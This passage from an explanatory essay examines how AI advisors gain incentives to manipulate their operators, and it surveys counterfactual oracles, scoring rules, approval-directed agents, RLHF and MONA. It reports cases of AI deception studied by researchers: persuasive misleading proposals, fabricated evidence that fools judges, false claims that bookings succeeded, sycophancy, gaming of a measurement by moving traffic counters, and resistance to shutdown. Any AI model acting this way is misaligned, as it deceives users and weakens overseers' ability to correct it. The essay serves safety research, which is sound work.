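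An advisor may also mistake hard choices for careless ones. Benavoli and colleagues show that people forced to choose between options they cannot compare will look irrational. If councillors cannot rank quieter streets against shorter journeys, they may pick one this week and the other the next. An advisor that learned from their votes would conclude that they often err, and would have less reason to leave decisions to them. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say that they cannot choose, and building AI systems that can represent preferences that leave some options unranked.

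*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) sets out conditions under which people keep control of a system regardless of how it reasons. The system must shut down when told to, the person must be vigilant enough to shut it down whenever continuing would be worse, and shutting it down must do no harm. Carey and Everitt prove that the system benefits the person on average if all three conditions hold. An advisor meets the first almost automatically, since it can do nothing if its operators ignore it. The other two are harder to meet, because the advisor must not impair its operators' judgement, and they must be able to manage without it. The conditions still allow some manipulation. Carey and Everitt's example is a system that cures cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power.

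### What if the advisor has nothing left to learn?

In the off-switch game, the AI defers because it can learn about the human's values from her decision. The more it already knows about them, the less it learns by deferring. At 99% confidence, the advisor gains only 0.1 by leaving the decision to a perfectly reliable operator, and an operator error rate of 2% is enough to make persuasion look better.

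Yudkowsky's institute calls this objection *fully updated deference*. *Problem of fully updated deference* explains that an uncertain AI may do better to learn all it can by observing people than to let them shut it down. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised part of this problem. In their game, the robot can learn about the human's preferences only from her decision. If it had another source, it might disable its off switch, learn what it needed to know, and then decide for itself.

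An AI that stops deferring to people may do little harm if what it has learned is correct, but it is dangerous if it has learned the wrong thing. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips and is uncertain only about their favourite colour. People try to stop it, reasoning that they know more about the colour than it does. It asks which colour they like, they say red, and it makes the paperclips red. A traffic advisor could fail similarly, though less spectacularly, if its designers had let it consider only travel time. It might ask the council whether mornings or evenings matter more, but treat every complaint about noise as a mistake.

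The same article reports a reply to Yudkowsky from Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*. Russell said the AI could become certain of something so wrong only if its designers had given every other possibility a probability of zero at the start. A well-designed AI, he said, would consider a wide range of preferences and act cautiously while uncertain. If its final utility function were off by only 0.1%, people would probably still do far better than they could by themselves.

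Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops investigating when it expects no more useful evidence, which may happen long before it is certain, and that it can foresee that moment and protect itself from interference until then. He expected any learning rule people can now write to settle on values far from human ones. According to the article, the crux is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. Nobody has shown how to rule this out for a very capable system. A commenter on another essay, *Updated deference is not a strong argument against the utility uncertainty approach to alignment*, concluded that designers who rely on uncertainty still need a learning method that eventually reaches the right answer.

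Designers cannot solve the problem by keeping the advisor permanently uncertain about what its operators want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that a robot defers more but becomes less useful when it is more uncertain about a person's preferences than the evidence warrants. The loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from, and an advisor that compares thousands of traffic policies would have many.

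An advisor that has stopped learning is less dangerous than a robot in the same position, because the council can still refuse. But the advisor no longer has any reason to help the council decide well. As in the acceptance argument, a refusal is only an obstacle to it, so it will choose its words for their effect on the vote.

### Advice for people who follow only part of it

An advisor that agrees with its operators about both values and facts may still recommend something other than the best policy, because it expects them not to follow its advice exactly. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) describes a system that recommends an action r in a situation x to a person, who then takes an action a with probability P(a | r, x). The system should therefore judge r by the actions it is likely to produce. If a driver typically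 brakes only 80% as hard as a car's display suggests, the display should suggest a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared to produce one of 4.

As the hospital example showed, people can lose by following only some steps of a policy. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also simulate a machine that wears out through a series of conditions until it breaks. In each condition, its owner can repair it or wait. If the owner always follows the advice, the best policy is to wait in the first four conditions and repair it in the last four.

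They then suppose that the owner never repairs the machine except when following the advice. As long as the owner follows it at least 88% of the time, the advisor should recommend the same policy. Below that level, the best recommendation changes several times as adherence falls, and an advisor that doesn't account for this can lose up to 13.34% of the value it could have achieved. If the owner's habit is to repair the machine once it has broken down, the loss is at most about 4%. The right advice therefore depends on both how often people ignore it and what they do instead.

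Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that the best recommendation always changes in steps like these. If adherence is high enough, the advisor can recommend what it would recommend to someone who always followed its advice. If adherence is low enough, it can do no better than recommend what people already do. The advisor also doesn't need to adjust its advice when decisions are independent, as when a doctor treats a series of unrelated patients. Ignored advice then wastes an opportunity but doesn't affect the next decision.

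They also prove that the best achievable result never gets worse as adherence rises, which they take as a reason to encourage people to follow good advice. The same result gives an advisor that chooses its own messages a reason to make its operators more compliant. Greater compliance would benefit the operators if the advisor's beliefs and values were right, but it would make them less likely to catch the advisor's mistakes. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026) models a gentler way to keep people following advice, in which a treatment program reduces its demands on patients when those demands are wearing them out.

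Adjusted advice can also mislead people who take it literally. A doctor who reads "keep to the current treatment" may conclude that the current treatment is better, when the advisor recommended it because it predicts that doctors will abandon the new one halfway. A driver who learns that the display exaggerates may start braking even less than it suggests. The advisor could avoid both problems by reporting the best policy separately from its prediction of how people will respond. For example, it could tell the hospital that the new treatment is better if doctors complete both steps, but that they should keep to the old one given how often they complete them now. The hospital could then decide to train its doctors instead.

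## Can an advisor be built that does not care whether its advice is taken?

In the traffic example, the advisor ranks messages by their results, so either a better policy or a more persuasive description could raise a message's rank. Its designers could instead have it report the policy that would lead to the best outcome if the council carried it out. This is *conditional advice*, which does not depend on how likely the council is to accept it.

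| Message | Chance of acceptance | Value if carried out | Score by results | Score as conditional advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban private cars, openly described | 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Ban private cars, as "Open Streets" | 50% | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Charge drivers | 90% | 40 | 36 | 40 |
| Retime the lights | 100% | 10 | 10 | 10 |

An advisor that ranks messages by their results sends "Open Streets". One that gives conditional advice also favours the ban, but it scores 100 under either description, so it gains nothing by hiding what the policy is or by making it clear. Designers have to settle the wording some other way, perhaps with a fixed format like a route planner's display, or with a separate program that they reward when readers correctly answer questions about the plan.

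### Drexler's argument

Karnofsky's tool would have given conditional advice, but he did not explain how developers could train a very capable system to do so. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, comes closer to an explanation. Drexler agrees that an advisor built to produce results would be dangerous, because it would at least distort its estimates of costs, benefits and risks to make fallible clients choose the policy it had found best. But he argues that developers can optimise advice for its results *given that the client follows it*. The expected value of an outcome given an action does not depend on how likely the action is. The charge is worth 40 if the council adopts it, whether the chance of that is 90% or 9%, so the advisor has no reason to change the chance.

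It relies on Drexler's expectation that advanced AI will consist of many services, each developed for a task, rather than one agent with lasting goals. Research produces components, development turns them into an advisor, and the advisor produces advice. Developers judge the product of each stage by a separate measure of performance. If they judge the advisor by how good its suggestions would be when applied, no stage rewards it for getting them applied.

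Drexler also expects competition between designs to keep each component to its task, because doing anything else uses resources. This discourages a component from spending effort on its own goals, but not from persuading people when persuasion raises its score. Suppose developers train an advisor on the records of real councils and reward it for the fall in traffic after each piece of advice. They may think they are rewarding good policies, but advice that a council ignored gets no reward, so they are also rewarding acceptance. Drexler's argument therefore needs a training score that is conditional on the advice being taken, and such scores are hard to construct.

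A conditional advisor may still recommend something terrible. Drexler notes that avoiding plans that meet an objective in perverse ways depends on how good the options are and how well they are assessed. Removing the advisor's motive to manipulate does not help with that. If the council forgot to mention that residents need to get to work, the ban would still rank first. But the council would see that the advisor was recommending a ban, and could correct the objective.

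### What conditional advice costs

The council refuses the ban and is left with the default, worth 0, although it would probably have accepted a charge worth 40. If a bridge is about to close and the default is worth −500, conditional advice still ranks the ban first, even though retiming the lights would certainly have avoided the disaster.

Drexler proposes asking the advisor for several options, with the projected costs, benefits and risks of each. The advisor can leave out any plan that another plan matches in every respect and beats in at least one, then let people choose among the rest, without combining everything into a single score. The council would then see the charge and the lights listed alongside the ban. Drexler thinks leaders would lose little by keeping the final choice, since a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and strategic decisions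 seldom have to be made in seconds. The list may get long, because when a council cares about ten things, most plans beat each rival on at least one of them. The council can shorten it by stating its limits in advance, such as "no bans".

A menu does not help with policies that fail when these particular operators carry them out. In the hospital example, conditional advice favours the new treatment, although doctors who follow each step only nine times in ten would do better with current practice. The designers could change the condition from "if doctors carry this out" to "if doctors adopt this and then behave as they usually do". The advisor would then correctly prefer current practice. But it would again be predicting how people behave, and if its message can affect that behaviour, it could gain by influencing them, for example by exaggerating the danger of skipping the second step. To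 avoid this, the designers would have to make it use a prediction of the doctors' behaviour that does not depend on what it tells them.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

An advisor that only makes forecasts may also benefit from influencing people. Suppose a council asks how likely a new bus route is to survive its first year, and publishes the answer. If the forecast is 80%, people rely on the route, and it has an 80% chance of surviving. If the forecast is 5%, people buy cars, and it has a 5% chance. Either forecast is accurate once published. But if the advisor is penalized by the squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 for survival, 0 for closure), its average penalty is 0.16 for the 80% forecast and about 0.05 for the 5% forecast. To reduce its penalty, the advisor predicts failure and thereby causes it, even though it has no preference about whether the route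 survives.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a forecaster, the *counterfactual oracle*, that cannot gain in this way. They assume the worst case, in which the forecaster is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to escape its makers' control, and has at least one possible answer that would persuade people to release it.

1. The oracle writes its answer, and a random device decides whether anybody will see it.
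2. Usually people do see it. The system first shuts the oracle down with a reward of 0, and then shows them the answer.
3. Occasionally the device triggers an *erasure*. Nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the event, and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The reward is therefore I × S(F, o), where F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, S is the accuracy score, and I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. The oracle gains nothing by persuading people, because its reward is 0 whenever they read its answer. Its best answer is the expected value of F *given that nobody reads the answer*. In the bus example, it would forecast the route's chances if no forecast were published.

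Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. With no published forecast, the profits were 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6, and for which the network forecast 6, therefore made 7.8. The network learned only from cases where its forecast was erased. Its error fell to zero in those cases, but when its forecasts were published, profits were 30% above them. An ordinary forecaster scored on published results would have forecast 10.5 for the same company. That forecast would have been exactly right, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, and publishing it would have raised the company's profit by 75%.

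The counterfactual oracle is thus somewhat less accurate when people read its forecasts. This is an advantage for warnings. If it forecasts gridlock in June, the council can prevent the gridlock, and the oracle is not penalized for being wrong.

### Why this suits predictions better than policies

An erasure has to produce a result that the automatic system can score. The system can score a forecast of how many cars will cross the bridge in June by counting them. But if the question is what the council should do about traffic, there is no result to score, because nobody reads the answer or carries it out. Designers could have a machine carry out the unread policy, but this would give the advisor the power to act.

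Armstrong and O'Rourke mention the same difficulty with the question "will this medical treatment work". The answer is useful only if people test the treatment after an erasure. A council could ask what a £5 charge would do to traffic, provided it committed to introducing the charge whenever an erasure occurred. The oracle can therefore assess policies that people have already thought of and are willing to try, but it is of little use for inventing new ones. People must also not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first might foresee this and predict a world in which they had read the second oracle's answer.

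Their other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, is better suited to recommendations. It can choose only from a short list of answers that people consider safe. A council could let it pick one of three policies by number, so it could not write a description such as "Open Streets". To judge a recommended research project, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding it along with another picked at random from the list, and rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice turns out. Because people read these answers, the oracle can still favour a self-fulfilling choice. The list also has to stay short. If the longest safe message is five bits, or 32 possible answers, people cannot safely get a ten-bit answer by asking two oracles for half each, unless they can check the first half before asking for the second. Otherwise each oracle might supply half of a dangerous message.

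### Planning for a world that does not react

Erasures take time and waste answers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposes simulating them instead. The system learns a model of the real world, and its designers specify how to alter a copy of that model. The system works out which action would be best in the altered world, then takes that action in the real one. In Holtman's version of the oracle, people in the altered world always see a blank screen. The system looks for the answer that best predicts what happens there and displays it to people in the real world. Nobody in the altered world can read the answer, so its wording cannot influence them.

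A *causal influence diagram* can show what such a change does. Its arrows show what affects what, a square marks the system's decision, and a diamond marks what the system values. For the traffic advisor, arrows lead from the message to the council's beliefs, from those beliefs to the vote, and from the vote to the traffic that the advisor values. The advisor can therefore gain by changing what councillors believe. If the designers delete the arrow from the message to the beliefs and fix the vote at "yes", the advisor gives conditional advice, because it plans for a council that adopts whatever policy the message names, however the message is worded.

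Fixing the vote is safer than telling the advisor to assume that the council has accepted, because acceptance can be evidence about the policy's value. Suppose the charge is worth 70 if the economy grows and 10 if it shrinks, and the two are equally likely, so its average value is 40. The council would accept a cheerful proposal in either case, but would accept a gloomy one only if the economy had grown by the time of the vote. An advisor that assumed acceptance would therefore value the charge at 70 with the gloomy proposal and 40 with the cheerful one, so it would write the gloomy one. If the designers fix the vote in the model, the vote is not evidence about the economy, and the charge is worth 40 with either proposal.

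Deleting an arrow removes only the incentives that run along it. If news of a proposed ban leads residents to sell their cars before the vote, the message affects traffic without passing through the council, and the advisor can still gain from that effect. Holtman acknowledges that soon after removing one unwanted incentive, he tends to notice less likely failures and indirect incentives that remain.

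The system must also predict what would happen in a situation it has never observed. Its records contain no cases where people saw a blank screen, and a real council's records contain no period when it adopted every recommendation. Holtman suggests learning from times when people received an answer to a different question, because that answer gave them as little information about the present question as a blank screen would. There is no equally simple substitute for data on a council that never refuses.

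### Rewarding honest forecasts about policies

Developers could train a conditional advisor on real results by asking it to forecast how well each policy would work, then rewarding accuracy. But they see results only for the policy the operators choose.

Suppose policy A would succeed 60% of the time and policy B 10%. The advisor knows this, and the council adopts whichever policy has the higher forecast. A common way to score forecasts is the quadratic rule, which pays

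2p − (p² + (1 − p)²),

where p is the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. If forecasts cannot affect events, an honest forecast has the highest expected score. Statisticians call such a rule *strictly proper*. An honest forecaster's expected score is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 on A and 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82 on B, because B's failure is easier to predict.

The advisor therefore does better if the council chooses B. It can arrange this by forecasting an accurate 10% chance of success for B and a false 5% for A. The council adopts B, which usually fails, as forecast. The advisor's record looks excellent, and nobody finds out that it lied about A. The scoring gave the advisor an interest in the council's choice, even though it did not care about either policy at the start.

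*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) explains that the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no symmetric scoring rule can reliably favour honesty if the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast. A symmetric rule, like the quadratic one, gives as high a score for correctly predicting failure as for correctly predicting success.

Competing experts can be just as misleading. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that wants to invest in solar or wind power and pays each expert for improving on the previous forecast. The current forecast gives solar a two-in-three chance of making a profit and wind two in five. The last expert agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a one-in-three chance. If she says so, the company picks wind, and she earns nothing because she has not changed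 the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, the worse investment, and she earns 2/9 on average for correcting the solar forecast.

### Choosing at random

Chen and colleagues prove that decision makers can restore honesty if they give every available action some chance of being chosen, and divide the score by that chance. Suppose the council adopts the policy with the higher forecast nine times in ten and the other policy one time in ten. An honest advisor's expected score is

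0.9 × (0.52 / 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.82 / 0.1) = 0.52 + 0.82 = 1.34.

The chances cancel out, so the advisor gets the same expected score whichever policy the council favours. If it forecasts 5% for A, its expected score on A falls from 0.52 to about −0.09, and it gains nothing in return. Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students will prepare equally for every question if any of them might be marked and those less likely to be marked count for proportionally more.

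This is the closest the theory comes to an advisor that does not care whether its advice is taken. But the council must sometimes adopt a policy it believes to be worse, which in the example lowers its chance of success from 60% to 55%. If it chose the worse policy only one time in a hundred, it would succeed 59.5% of the time, but it would have to multiply the advisor's score by 100 on those occasions, so the reward would depend mostly on luck. The chance of choosing the worse policy can be as small as the council likes, but not zero. Operators who are certain to refuse some policies, as anyone would refuse a plan to kill people, therefore cannot use this method to get honest forecasts about those policies.

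Other methods avoid the random choice, each with a condition of its own.

*Advice can be scored against a fact that the decision does not affect.* *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) describes a score that values the recommended action using an outside event, whether or not anyone followed the recommendation. Suppose the council must decide tonight whether to grit the roads. Gritting costs 2, snow on untreated roads costs 10, and the chance of snow is 30%. Gritting costs less on average (2 against 3), so the advisor should recommend it. In the morning the council knows whether it snowed and can score the advice, even if it ignored the recommendation. The method works here because gritting does not change the weather. It fails for a congestion charge, because the unknown fact is the charge's own effect.

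*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes forecasting a substitute outcome that people can observe for every policy, whether or not it is adopted. For example, a council might ask the advisor to predict how a panel of engineers will rate each policy next month. The council can then score every forecast and adopt whichever policy it likes. But the advisor learns to predict the panel's ratings, including its mistakes.

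*Joint Scoring Rules* avoids Othman and Sandholm's result by making two advisors compete, rewarding each for forecasting better than the other. The decision maker uses the more favourable forecast for each policy. Suppose both advisors forecast 5% for A and 10% for B. They tie, and each scores 0. If one switches to an honest 60% for A, the council adopts A, and the honest advisor beats the other by about 0.6 on average. Neither advisor gains from an easily predicted failure, since it helps both equally. The same reasoning applies to the gloomy bus forecast. But competition prevents dishonest forecasts only if another advisor knows the truth and wants to win, and two advisors that both wanted cars banned could ignore the scores.

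The random choice also assumes that the advisor cares only about its score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), by Craig Boutilier, considers experts who also care which decision their forecasts lead to, and adds compensation for decisions they dislike. An expert who is fully compensated has no incentive to misreport her forecast to change the decision. To use this on an AI advisor, developers would have to know what else it valued and be able to offer that as compensation.

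### Paying the advisor by results

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study decision makers who will not choose at random. An expert recommends one action and forecasts its result, and the decision maker always follows the recommendation. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a scoring rule encourages honesty in this setting only if it amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the result.

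Suppose 100 shares each pay £1 if the policy succeeds, and the price rises steadily from nothing for the first share to £1 for the last. If policy A has a 60% chance of success, an advisor that recommends it buys shares until the price reaches 60p. It pays about £18 for 60 shares that return £36 on average, a gain of £18. If B has a 10% chance, an advisor that recommends it buys only ten shares and gains about 50p. The advisor therefore recommends A, and the council can work out how likely A is to succeed from the number of shares the advisor buys.

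Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a decision maker using this method cannot also strictly reward accuracy about anything except the recommended action's expected value and facts that do not depend on the decision. Suppose the best policy has four equally likely results, while a bad policy has one certain result. A quadratic score for predicting the exact result would average 0.25 for the best policy and 1 for the bad one, so the advisor would recommend the bad one. This is a problem for Drexler's menu, which is supposed to describe the particular costs and risks of every option. The decision maker can elicit all of that by choosing at random, but not by giving the advisor shares.

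Giving the advisor a share in the result also gives it an interest in acceptance again. This problem does not arise in Oesterheld and Conitzer's model, because the decision maker always follows the expert's recommendation. A council may refuse, so an advisor with a share gains from a good policy only if the council adopts it. Its expected payment is the acceptance formula multiplied by the size of its share. In the road closure example, the misleading slogan was worth twice as much to the advisor as the honest explanation, and it still would be if the advisor's only interest were a 1% share. The share aligns the advisor's interests with the result, but it also gives the advisor a reason to mislead the council whenever they disagree about how to achieve that result.

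### An advisor without goals

Rewards might matter less if the system only described the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a non-agentic system called Scientist AI, which would try to explain the world rather than act in it or please people. One part would produce theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system could help researchers and check the plans of other AI systems by estimating how likely those plans are to cause harm.

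A council could ask such a system how likely traffic is to fall by a fifth if the city charges drivers £5. The system would give a conditional forecast without trying to influence whether the council went ahead. But the council could also ask which announcement would most likely reduce traffic, and an accurate answer might be the text of "Open Streets". The system would still have no goal, but anyone who acted on its answer would be using a message chosen for its effect on people. So the safety of the advice depends on the questions asked as well as the system.

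Self-fulfilling forecasts are a problem here too. If the council asks about the bus route and will publish the answer, 80% and 5% would each be correct if published, so an advisor committed to accuracy could give either. The council has to ask what would happen if nobody read the answer, as with the counterfactual oracle.

Finally, a system that estimates probabilities does not come up with policies, so the council needs people or another program to propose them. A program that tried thousands of policies and kept the one with the best forecast would tend to pick one that the system had overrated. The program would also need a goal, and its designers would have to decide whether that goal included getting the policy adopted.

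Operators could undo all this work through their choice of advisor. Drexler warns that if developers measure success by demand, competition will favour systems whose advice is appealing, even when it is harmful. Suppose ten companies sell advisors that are all trained to give conditional advice but differ by accident in how attractively they write. Councils renew contracts for the advisors whose proposals they like. After a few rounds, only the most attractive writers are still on the market, although none of them has ever calculated the chance that its advice would be accepted.

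## Does rewarding the operators' approval produce advice they want?

Councils that keep renewing the contracts of writers whose proposals they find attractive are unintentionally selecting advisors for their ability to win approval. Developers can do this deliberately by using people's approval as the reward in training. This is convenient when nobody can score a policy by its results. It also removes one motive for deception. The advisor that disguised the car ban as "Open Streets" did so because it valued the ban at 100, whereas an advisor trained only to win approval would not care whether the city banned cars.

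The AI would still propose Open Streets if the council liked it best, so a lot depends on when the council gives its approval and what it knows by then. Suppose the council rates three proposals from 0 to 10.

| Proposal | Rating on reading it | Rating a year later | Rating after careful study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban private cars, as "Open Streets" | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Charge drivers | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Charge drivers, and move the traffic counters to quiet streets | 5 | 9 | 2 |

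The Open Streets proposal reads well, but the council regrets it once drivers cannot get in. The proposal to move the traffic counters looks slightly odd, but a year later the council sees a huge fall in recorded traffic, although most of that fall isn't real. Engineers with enough time would have spotted both problems in advance.

An advisor rewarded for the first rating proposes Open Streets, one rewarded for the second moves the counters, and only one rewarded for the third proposes the plain charge. The first rating is close to acceptance and the third to endorsement. No council can study every proposal as carefully as the third rating requires, so the advisor would usually have to predict what the council would conclude after careful study.

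### Approval on the spot

Developers train most chatbots partly with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate or compare answers, and developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether rewarding human approval makes answers better or only more convincing. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The judges earned more when they were right.

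| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Judges' error rate before training | Judges' error rate after | Rise in wrong outputs accepted (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on general chatbot ratings | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% | 23.5 |
| Questions, reward model trained on ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% | 24.1 |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% | 18.3 |

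The outputs barely became more accurate. In the second case, the judges' accuracy was below chance. That reward model had learned from people who judged without a time limit, so giving raters more time did not prevent the problem. The trained models quoted evidence selectively or made it up, and wrote incorrect programs that passed every test the judges thought of. A detection method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code did no better than chance on these models.

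These results are from 2024, on models that were small even then, and a council can spend more than three minutes checking advice. But a traffic policy is harder to check than a passage of text, and nobody has a correct answer to compare it with.

Raters also reward agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, 2023) studied *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. According to *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), that study showed that language models tend to confirm users' beliefs, and gave some evidence that RLHF contributes.

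In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, the episode does not show how much the ratings contributed.

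Williams and colleagues tested that kind of reward in simulation. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked it to book a flight or something similar, but the booking tool failed. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the user should travel at all. In another, the model acted as a therapist for users who described a temptation such as drug use, and it learned to encourage the users who would rate encouragement well.

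The researchers had written these users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment cannot show how common such users are. But even when only 2% of the therapist's users were open to this kind of influence, the model learned to recognise them from hints that they were gullible or dependent, and treated everyone else properly. If an advisor served a hundred councils and flattered two of them, an inspector who checked ten at random would miss both about 81% of the time.

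The remedies Williams and colleagues tried were only partly effective. Mixing safety examples into training hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests, so the model looked safer than it was. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

### Predicting what careful operators would approve

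The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2014 that an AI should take the actions people would approve of after thinking them over. Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, a version of his essay on the subject, describes an AI called Arthur and a human overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

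For an advisor, the action is sending a message. Hugh might give Open Streets a 9 if he were in a hurry, but after a few hours with the street plans he would find the barriers and rate the message badly for hiding them. Arthur therefore has no reason to send it, even if it would have fooled the real Hugh. Like policy alignment, this design evaluates a plan by people's own standards, but it uses the judgment they would reach after time to think.

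Arthur only predicts the result of Hugh's thinking, so Hugh does not have to do the thinking each time. The imagined Hugh can therefore spend hours on a decision that the real one would make in seconds, and can have powerful computers and many assistants. He also only has to say which of the available actions looks best now, whereas designers who gave an AI a goal and left it to pursue that goal forever would have to be right about every outcome it might bring about. Christiano wanted to start with simple systems and simple overseers and improve both together, with each system helping people to oversee the next.

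The drawback is that Arthur acts only on what looks good to both it and Hugh. In chess, it would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, even if they aren't, unless Hugh could rate something more basic, such as how Arthur explores possible moves.

Arthur's choices also depend on how Hugh rates actions. Suppose Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always rates the best option 1 and everything else 0, Arthur expects a rating of 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for staying put, so it crosses. If Hugh instead rates a safe crossing 1, staying put 0.999 and a collapse 0, Arthur expects 0.99 for crossing and 0.999 for staying put, so it stays put. An advisor trained on votes for the best policy would gamble as Arthur does in the first case, because a vote does not record how bad the other outcomes would have been.

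Christiano expected mistakes in this design to be mild. He thought that if Hugh were apathetic and rated actions carelessly, Arthur would behave half-heartedly, and people would soon notice unless Hugh deliberately approved of hiding the problem. The experiments by Wen and colleagues are evidence against this, because rewarding what looked right to raters produced mistakes that were harder to see, even though the raters did not want the models to hide them.

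### Keeping the overseer informed

The overseer therefore has to know enough to see through an attractive proposal. Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents*, also by Christiano, describes a procedure for this:

1. One learning system proposes an action, and in 99% of cases the AI simply takes it.
2. In the other 1%, a second learning system decides whether to challenge the proposal. If it does not, the AI goes ahead.
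3. If it does, a human operator examines the proposal with the help of as many AI assistants as she needs. She gives each learner +1 or −1, depending on whether the proposal was good and whether the challenge was justified.

The first learner is trained only on the cases she scores, so it should always propose what would do well under review. The counterfactual oracle also learns only from rare cases, but nobody reads its answers in those cases. She reads the first learner's proposals closely, so they can still influence her when she scores them.

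Christiano named three requirements. The AI must be able to explain its proposals well enough for good ones to be distinguished from bad ones. The operator and her assistants must be able to judge the explanations. Proposals must not corrupt the review itself. The operator might recover from a misleading claim about traffic, because the second learner can rebut it. But a threat to the operator, or an attack on her computer, might get a good score before she hears any rebuttal.

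He had once suggested passing each message through a slightly less intelligent "watchdog" program first. He dropped the idea because the other learners might implicitly communicate with the watchdog, so its limited intelligence would guarantee little. He did not settle how well the procedure would resist manipulation by an AI much more intelligent than its users.

His other main worry was whether anyone could build such a system without giving it internal goals. To predict Hugh's ratings well, Arthur might pursue accurate predictions as a goal. Christiano suggested also using Hugh's approval to choose each step of Arthur's reasoning, so that Arthur would not search for errors in Hugh's ratings. One critic replied that Hugh could misjudge these steps too, so this only moves the errors down a level.

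In 2026, a researcher who had always doubted Christiano's methods for building these systems returned to the idea, hoping to save it. He compared two designs. The first AI tries to get a good evaluation from people in the future, so it may benefit from deceiving them. The second judges each plan by how its model of the person as they are now reacts to it, and the modeled person dislikes a plan to deceive them. He argued that people sometimes work like the second AI. For example, someone who is proud of being honest and admires a friend who values honesty will not usually try to trick that friend into thinking them honest, because they imagine the friend objecting as soon as the plan comes to mind.

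This makes it plausible that a capable mind can work this way, but not that training would produce such a mind. The researcher pointed out two obstacles and did not claim to have overcome them. An AI would have to judge so many plans that it would need a learned imitation of the person, and the imitation might go wrong. The person might also have no opinion to imitate when a plan relied on unfamiliar science. A commenter added that no feedback would correct an imagined person's approval if it diverged from what is good.

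### Waiting for the results

Such feedback would most obviously come from results, though results can mislead people too. The customer with no flight would have found out at the airport and could have given the false claim a low rating there. But in another simulation by Williams and colleagues, users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a pleasant experience at first and gave better ratings afterwards, so the model learned to leave out the dangers. The researchers acknowledged that this setting was unrealistic, but it shows that delaying the rating helps only if the harm has appeared by then.

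Results also give an advisor a reason to affect how people measure them. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, studied this problem at Google DeepMind. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system chooses each step for the reward it brings now plus the rewards it leads to later:

r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

An early step can therefore increase the total reward by making a later evaluation easier to pass. If a council rewards the traffic advisor both on reading the proposal and a year later, Open Streets gets 9 + 3 = 12, the plain charge 6 + 7 = 13, and the charge with moved counters 5 + 9 = 14. The advisor moves the counters because that option has the highest total.

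MONA stands for *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*. The system chooses each step only for

rᵢ + Aᵢ,

where rᵢ is the immediate reward for that step and Aᵢ is an overseer's estimate, made without seeing the results, of how useful the step will be later. The system still gets credit for planning ahead, but only where the overseer can see why the plan should work. Moving the counters now earns nothing for the favourable figures a year later. The council does not have to detect the trick. It only has to see no good reason for moving the counters.

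Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three artificial settings, giving both methods the same rewards.

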